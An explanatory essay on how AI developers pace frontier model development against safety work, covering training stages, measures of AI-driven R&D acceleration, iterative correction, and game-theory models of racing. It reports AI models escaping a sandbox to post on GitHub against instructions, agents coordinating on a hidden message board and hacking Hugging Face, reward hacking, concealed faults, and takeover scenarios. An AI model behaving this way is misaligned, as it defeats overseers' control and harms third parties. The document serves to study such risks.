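# Balancing the speed of AI development against safety

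## How an AI developer sets its pace

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. The early ones were chatbots, but current ones also work for hours as agents, writing and running code, searching the web and operating other software to achieve a goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

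Methods for making AI models safe are less mature than methods for building them. Developers worry about misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Each company therefore has to decide how fast to train, use and release stronger models while the safety work is unfinished.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that it means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm this, not halting training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. The two definitions can differ in practice, because a company could slow its average rate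 of improvement and still reach a dangerous capability early if one training run went unexpectedly well.

### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, a long and costly stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, mainly by predicting the next fragment of text. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data, test copies of the partly trained model, and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or every three months, whichever came sooner, even during training.

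Nearly everything is still reversible at this point. The company can stop the run and delete the weights, though it would lose money and weeks of time. Theft is the exception because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one reason for moving its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. Only management can stop a run, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin.

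In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. RL turns a text predictor into a useful agent, but it can also teach the model to satisfy the scorer without doing the job. Safety staff train the model on examples of good conduct, attack it with hostile prompts and read transcripts of its work. They also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can go back and retrain if they notice a fault. But they may miss a fault, and going back to a checkpoint does not undo damage to someone else's computers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and detected this only after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging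 Face. The engineers who run the training can halt it at any time, but they need a reason, and tests may not reveal one because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may behave differently than in ordinary use.

Staff then start using the model themselves, often well before any public release. During this internal deployment, engineers give the model coding, experiments and data analysis. The safety work consists of restricting what the model can touch, monitoring what it does, and judging whether it could sabotage the company's work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined one such judgement in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the sabotage risk from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A company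 can cut off a model's access at once, but it is harder to remove code the model has already written into company systems or to undo the effect of its experimental results on the next model. Management again decides when internal use begins, and Anthropic's management has now committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research.

The company next releases some models to a restricted group of outside customers while it improves its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It knows who these customers are and can revoke any one customer's access. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 before releasing it more widely.

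General release is the last stage and the hardest to reverse. The developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can patch or withdraw it, but it cannot undo a fraud or break-in that the model has already helped with. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model. Developers often defend release in steps as iterative deployment, in which the faults found at each step inform the next. How well this works depends heavily on correction time, the time from a fault's first effect to a verified fix. If correction takes longer than the gap between models, the next model is released with the same fault.

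Outsiders have little formal power over an AI developer's pace in the United States. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Amodei's proposal would let outsiders see more by giving outside experts, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to a developer. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, but his list of their tasks does not include a veto.

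### What speed consists of

A developer can adjust some parts of its speed more easily than others. Growth in computing power (compute) is the slowest to change, because it depends on money, chips and electricity that companies arrange far ahead. More compute allows bigger training runs and more experiments, but it can also produce a one-off jump that looks like a change of pace. Benjamin Todd raises this possibility about Anthropic's Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He reasons that the model costs about five times more, which suggests that it is about five times larger, and that Anthropic could not keep up that rate of increase.

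A company can slow down without giving up any chips by shifting compute and staff from capability research to safety work or serving customers. Anthropic did something similar when it delayed pretraining. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

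Perplexity is a fairly exact gauge of progress in pretraining. It measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely options. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how perplexity has improved across its models and proposed it as a pacing measure. A speed limit based on perplexity would have a large gap, since a company could hold perplexity steady and still make its models far more capable through reinforcement learning.

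The time between models is shorter than public release dates suggest. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The public, meanwhile, saw Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Testing has to fit into the gaps between models, but longer testing slows a company only if the company delays the next training run or the model's internal use until the tests end. Otherwise, it tests one model while training another.

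The last part is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a model that takes over much of the coding and experimentation brings the next model sooner, that model does still more of the work, and each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build another. Unlike compute or staffing, this part speeds itself up if left alone.

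### How fast the frontier is moving

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparation, not for a slowdown now. The economics blog Noahpinion identifies three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. The available measurements bear on the first claim, but they do not all measure the same thing.

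The best-known measure of AI progress is task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic says this length now doubles about every four months, down from an estimate of seven in March 2025. A seven-month doubling multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, and a four-month doubling multiplies it by eight. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, handled tasks of four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 handled tasks of 12 hours. If testers spent six weeks on a model that handles 12-hour tasks, the trend would reach about 15 hours by the time they finished. Recent values are rough, however, because METR's tasks are nearly saturated. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of its original tasks took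 people eight hours or less and that even the expanded set was close to saturation.

Anthropic also publishes the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean faster development. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without the next model arriving any sooner, if people would have done that work as quickly or if a harder part of the work sets the schedule. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

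Counts of code can also overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but said the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is Amdahl's law, which says that the benefit of speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the work. If coding takes a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate a speedup of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, though some of his colleagues disagree.

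Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. There is good reason to discount this estimate. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 METR study in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI but believed it sped them up. METR could not complete the follow-up, partly because developers now refuse to work without AI and so cannot serve as a comparison group. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026).

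The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks inside the company. METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their wider judgement that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The researchers were confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and they attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to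 AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added to the data, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The 1.4 figure fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had lagged on this kind of index and was partly catching up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and that METR got a higher number because it included unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fills in values between releases in one of its analyses, because a company can otherwise appear to improve faster merely by releasing more often.

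Readers cannot settle these questions themselves and must rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which is a serious reason to withhold them.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Nicholas Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), its policy defines this as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at ...", with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below two, and in September it still found no sustained doubling. Using the unredacted August report, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in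 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no. On November 9 Anthropic published its view that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

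These statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about a trend. The timing of benchmark scores is more troubling, because they measure research that is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A developer that waits for the scores will slow down late. It can slow down earlier by acting on forecasts, but then outsiders have to trust forecasts they cannot see.

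### The pressures on both sides

Competition is the most immediate reason to hurry. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of its lead of several months by holding Mythos back, so a company can lose first place by delaying a few months. New models also bring in the revenue that pays for the next round of compute. Before it went public in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

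Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can improve safety by pulling others towards better practice, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because a company can set an example from second place and the example is, in his view, still far from adequate. They disagree about whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety outweighs its influence on their speed, and nobody has measured either.

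Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But moving quickly risks harms that nobody can reverse. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. These agents would be as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable.

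How much a slowdown helps depends on which danger it reduces. A state hazard is the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability, and a step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Postponing a training run postpones a step, but the models already in use still pose a risk every month. The delay helps if the company uses the time to reduce both hazards. Amodei thinks there was little to do with extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models do show faults such as deception, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

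## Whether safety can be learned by trial and correction

Amodei's case for an extra year or two depends on the view that safety improves as researchers study a model, find and fix its faults, and apply what they learned to the next one. Most engineering works like this. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. But this method works only if people survive the failures and have time to learn from them, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether either condition will continue to hold.

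### The case for learning from weaker systems

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out OpenAI's plan to build successively stronger systems, release them, and learn from how they behave in the world. The company wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said detailed advance planning would be of limited use because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also said a gradual transition would give governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low.

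OpenAI said it would significantly change its approach if the harms of release, such as empowering malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, outweighed the benefits. It thought safety would be easier to achieve if AI advanced more slowly past human ability, and that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. It also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, but gave no way to measure either.

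The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's plan to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The worry is that a company that profits from continuing also decides when the danger has become real.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI based its plan on the assumption that AGI will arrive through a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning how to make each one safe by studying the one before it. It had previously expected a sudden jump, in which case earlier systems would be useful mainly for practising caution. Releasing systems helps safety if progress is continuous, but may only bring the jump closer if there is one. OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

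OpenAI gave GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of its old thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting this history. According to The Decoder, he argues that GPT-2's gradual release was already an example of iterative deployment. If he is right, iteration doesn't by itself favour speed. A company can wait a week or a year between steps, and the right wait depends on how long the learning takes.

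Anthropic's argument is more about research than release. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it says that scientific progress usually needs constant testing against "ground truth", and that researchers who rely on theory alone will fix problems that never arise and miss ones that do. It also says this testing needs frontier models, because some serious faults may appear only near human-level ability and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to settle alone. Anthropic acknowledged that building frontier models for safety research can accelerate the technology it worries about. It trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

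In the same document, Anthropic describes optimistic scenarios, in which existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. It warns that this evidence is seriously limited because the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose that weak models are certain to behave well in an optimistic world and 90% likely to in a pessimistic one. Seeing them behave well then multiplies the odds of the optimistic world by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. A bad failure is more informative because it counts heavily against the optimistic scenarios.

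### What extra time is good for

Amodei applies this reasoning to delay, arguing that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

On this argument, the value of a month's delay depends on how closely the available models resemble the dangerous ones. Developers lose little by delaying early, but researchers also learn little from it. Delaying later is much more useful, but that is when the models are worth the most money and competitors are closest behind.

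Amodei's comparison to work on bacteria may also apply to today's alignment research, if models a few years from now differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023. He has a partial answer, since the faults he fears most already exist in a form that researchers can observe. They can therefore study those faults now, but their repairs may not work on later models.

Paul Christiano argued in his three Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake hard later. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) introduces the lectures. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks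 only for himself.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano said that if a company builds a very powerful model and then delays its use for safety reasons, the model may leak or somebody may steal it. Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) and adds that the company would then be in a close race with a thief even less able to handle the model safely. Companies therefore need to build security before a late pause, which they can do without learning anything new about alignment. Economists have tried to estimate the value of such a delay, but much of it depends on how a company uses the time.

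### What the method needs

Trial and correction improves safety only if faults become visible and the harm they cause is survivable. Researchers must also be able to find the cause and make a repair that carries over to stronger models, and the whole correction must take less time than the next step in capability.

The five conditions are harder to meet together than they look separately. If each held for 90% of faults, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%. They probably aren't independent, because a model that hides a fault also makes the cause harder to find.

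In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a case in which trial and correction seems to have worked. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods and gave a limited number of staff access. The model did things that existing tests had not covered. In one evaluation, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub.

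OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks and trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task, not just single actions. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

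This is good evidence that correction is possible, though the account comes from OpenAI, which also graded its own misses. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post but could not fully undo the leak, because other people had already seen the technique, and six later record-setting entries on that benchmark cite it. The leak did no harm only because the information itself was harmless.

The attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month. OpenAI had found and repaired faults in a model that staff were watching closely, but it had missed the message board that other models were sharing. Mowshowitz reports that as details came out, many people became far more alarmed about alignment and about OpenAI's supervision of its systems.

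### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument against relying on iteration in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weak systems and may get thousands of tries on harmless ones. But at some level of capability, he argues, a misaligned AI could kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the failure, so alignment has to work the first time anyone runs a system at that level. He calls this the first critical try.

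Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by comparing the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but conditions in space are different and nobody can repair it there. Probes built by competent people have failed this way.

Another critic, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that developers will probably cope if they can see problems and fix them. He concludes that most of the ways AI could end in disaster involve a breakdown of this process, and that safety research should concentrate on those cases. His argument leaves out the possibility that a company sees a fault it could repair but, under competitive pressure, releases the next model anyway. The company could then fail even though iteration would have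 worked with enough time.

#### Whether the harm is survivable

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, thinks alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him arguing that no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else, because a new model needs enormous capital and improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise expects safeguards to evolve "incrementally with our models".

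Smooth progress addresses the fear of a sudden jump but not the fear of speed, because it could still cover in one year what used to take ten, which Christiano considers possible. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports an example from his second lecture. On a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, the share AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in the year to November 2026. That rise need not include a sudden jump, but a safeguard designed at the start of it would soon have to work on a very different model.

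Christiano agrees that the failures so far have been survivable. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s "dangerous moment"*, he told reporters in October that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had caused "very small-scale harms". He worries that the same behaviour in much stronger systems could cause irreversible harm. In the Patel interview, he imagined a similar incident involving a "GPT-10" and thought humanity could find it hard to recover.

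Mowshowitz suspects that many people disagree with Christiano here because they doubt that such an incident would escalate. He suggests that the AI might obtain its reward and stop seeking more control, or decide that the risks were too great, or that somebody might notice before the damage became too hard to undo. These outcomes are plausible, but a company could only hope for them, since none is a safeguard it has tested.

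#### Whether the fault shows itself

Wentworth worries that training can teach a model to hide its faults. RLHF strengthens whatever looks good to the person judging, including behaviour that only looks good. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Christiano says the problem persists in current models. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

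On the other side, weak models are bad at hiding things, so their faults give early warning of what stronger models might do. The Hugging Face attack is the best example. Christiano, as 80,000 Hours summarises him, thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, mainly without agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely. If he is right, developers saw much of how the disaster they fear most could unfold, with very little harm done.

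This advantage probably shrinks as models improve. Developers can count only the faults they find, so a drop in reported faults could mean that models are behaving better or hiding more of their faults. To tell which, researchers need another check, such as planting known faults and seeing how many their methods catch.

#### Whether the repair carries over

Yudkowsky argues that some problems will naturally first appear in dangerous systems. A model with no realistic chance of overpowering its developers has little reason to try, whatever its aims are. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how it would act if it could succeed.

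*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98%, is unjustified. Leike's incremental approach gives one reason to doubt that confidence. Developers need a safeguard to hold for only one modest step at a time, not all the way from today's models to a superintelligence, and after each step they can test it again and improve it. This works if the steps are small and the tests are good, so the questions of speed and concealment still matter.

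The reply's author says that Christiano, among others, had made most of its points before. Christiano's 2026 warnings are more interesting because he does not think iteration was always hopeless. He now calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and says RLHF "will probably break down at some point". He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

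Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described nearly the same dangers a decade ago. The timing Christiano expects has changed quickly. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He calls such figures subjective opinion, and two informal estimates made two months apart are weak evidence of a trend. But Christiano once gave reasons for optimism about iteration, and he now worries mainly about how little time there is for it.

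### Whether a repair arrives in time

Correcting a fault means detecting it, diagnosing it, repairing it and checking the repair. Suppose detection takes 20 days, diagnosis 10, repair 20 and checking 30, for a total of 80 days. These numbers are invented, and in the case of the shared message board, detection alone took months. If new models come out 120 days apart, the company finishes with 40 days to spare. If they come out 60 days apart, the next model is already in use when the repair is ready, so both models have the fault.

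If the company's models come 60 days apart, it can hold each new one back by 20 days. Models then come every 80 days, a moderate slowdown to three quarters of the former pace.

Even a gap of 120 days may be too short for an 80-day correction if the company has to apply the repair during training. With 50 days of reinforcement learning before release, the repair has to be ready when that training starts, on day 70. A repair to the pretraining data would have to be ready even earlier.

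Recent models have been released in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 only 48 days apart, though they belong to different lines of models. In late November Mowshowitz, who covers AI full-time, had yet to write his planned assessments of OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and thought he had not given Google's Gemini Neon the coverage it deserved. The important measure is how often the model in use becomes capable enough that old safeguards might fail, and release dates are an imperfect guide to this, partly because a small update may add little danger.

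Rare faults take longer to find and correct. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 sessions and people use the model for 5,000 sessions a day. On average, it first appears after 20 days. If the company allows only 500 sessions a day, the average wait is 200 days. Limited release reduces the harm a fault can do, but it also delays the discovery of rare faults, so a company that limits access also has to look for them deliberately.

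Checking that a repair worked is similarly difficult. If a fault occurs on average once every 20 days, the company has a 22% chance of seeing no faults in the 30 days after a repair that did nothing (e^(−30/20) ≈ 0.22). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 60 days. In the example, waiting 60 days instead of 30 raises the correction time from 80 days to 110.

Replaying old failures, as OpenAI did, lets staff test a repair without waiting for the situation to arise again. But a replay mostly tests whether the model still fails in the old way. OpenAI also notes that its replays can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and that the model might not misbehave every time. Researchers therefore need other experiments to find out whether a repair removed the cause of a fault or only the symptom they noticed.

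### If AI speeds up both the research and the repairs

AI may shorten the time between models, but it can also help find and fix faults. Suppose correcting a fault takes time *T* and capability steps are separated by an interval *I*. If AI makes capability research *a* times faster and correction *c* times faster, the fault is still fixed before the next step when *c*/*a* is greater than *T*/*I*. With an 80-day correction and a 120-day interval, correction can speed up less than research and still finish in time, as long as *c* is more than two thirds of *a*.

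Some parts of correction are much easier to speed up than others, so Amdahl's law applies to safety work too. The second column of the table below shows the case where AI makes diagnosis and repair ten times faster, and the third shows the case where it also halves the time for detection and checking.

| Stage | Original (days) | Faster diagnosis and repair | Faster detection and checking too |
|---|---|---|---|
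| Detection | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Diagnosis | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 53 | 28 |

If capability research becomes twice as fast, models come 60 days apart, which leaves just enough time for a 53-day correction. If it becomes three times as fast, they come 40 days apart. Detection and checking alone take 50 days, so the correction would no longer fit unless AI sped up those steps too.

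AI can help with detection and checking. A monitor can read every transcript, which people can't, and many copies of a model can run through test situations at once. But it is harder to know whether the results are right. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that safety is often harder to measure, and so harder to optimise, than an ability such as solving maths problems. Safety researchers often have to work out what to score before they can ask an AI to raise the score, as capability researchers do.

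Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours because agents solved most of the problems people used to bring. But agents needed a person's help at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. This suggests that AI will speed up writing and testing repairs sooner than it speeds up judging whether a fault exists or whether a repair is good enough.

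There is some direct evidence of an imbalance. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #194* a finding that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, underperforms on safety research tasks. One result on one model isn't conclusive, and developers could train for this kind of work. But OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

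The reviewers may also share the faults of the models they review. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI systems. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, up to 10% get past both, and at 10% the second review adds nothing. Using a weaker but better understood model as one of the reviewers may help, though it may miss what a stronger model is doing.

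Christiano thinks AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and he gives this as an example of how quickly things could change. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning research could see similar gains, though it is messier and depends more on computing power. Safety experiments also need computing power, so a shortage would slow them too. A company can change the balance by giving safety teams a larger share of its computers and AI agents, which raises *c* and lowers *a*.

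A comment on *The Checklist*, an Alignment Forum essay, proposes using huge amounts of AI labour to buy time once AIs are nearly capable enough to take over safety work from people. Part of this labour would go into demonstrating risks clearly enough to make companies and governments more willing to coordinate. The commenter would want more than three years between AIs reaching that level and staying competitive requiring substantially superhuman AI. Christiano told Patel that on the current path there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year.

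## Economic models of racing, pausing and delay

A company may know that it needs more time to correct its AI models but not take it, because a rival could use that time to pull ahead. Economists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their game-theory models leave out most of how companies build AI, but they show which assumptions lead companies to race or hold back.

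### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present an early model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. They assume this AI will be very powerful, so each team badly wants to finish first. A team can go faster by skimping on safety. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

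In a two-team example with invented numbers, a team's safety level *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other.

If the leader's ability is 0.2 higher than the other team's and it chooses safety *s*, the other team can just beat it by choosing *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth *s* − 0.2 to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The other team therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is no higher than 0.2/*e*. With enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose safety up to 0.5 and still win. With enmity of 0.8, the limit falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75% even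 though the teams' abilities are unchanged.

In *Racing to the precipice*, having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can information about a rival's ability. For example, a trailing team that knows the leader's ability can work out exactly how much safety to give up to overtake it, which it couldn't do otherwise.

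Each team decides only once, though. Real companies watch each other for years and can respond, which may give them a reason to hold back.

### When two companies hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that keep responding to each other. At every moment each company chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its speeds over time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, both face a hazard, which is the risk per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. They can avoid the hazard by moving along the threshold at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

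A company's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both companies earn more when they advance together. Each company discounts future profits at a rate *r*. If both start at the threshold and pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no danger, and each company's future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but each company could lose everything, so the hazard λ acts like an extra discount rate. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, future profits from racing are worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times current yearly profit.

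If *r* is 0.4 a year, α − β is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.4 − 0.15) = 4. Racing is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 at a hazard of 0.1 a year, but 3.3 at a hazard of 0.2. The companies do better by racing together when the hazard is below 0.15 and by pacing together when it is above.

This comparison counts only the companies' profits. At a hazard of 0.1, they prefer racing even though it carries a 39% chance of disaster within five years (1 − e^(−0.5)). Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that accounted for the harm to others would pace more readily.

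The companies' joint preference does not determine what each will do alone. At a hazard of 0.1, a company that races forever gets at least 5, whatever its rival does, because the rival can never get ahead of it. That is more than the 4 it would get from pacing, so neither company would keep pacing forever. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.15, the same cutoff as in the joint comparison.

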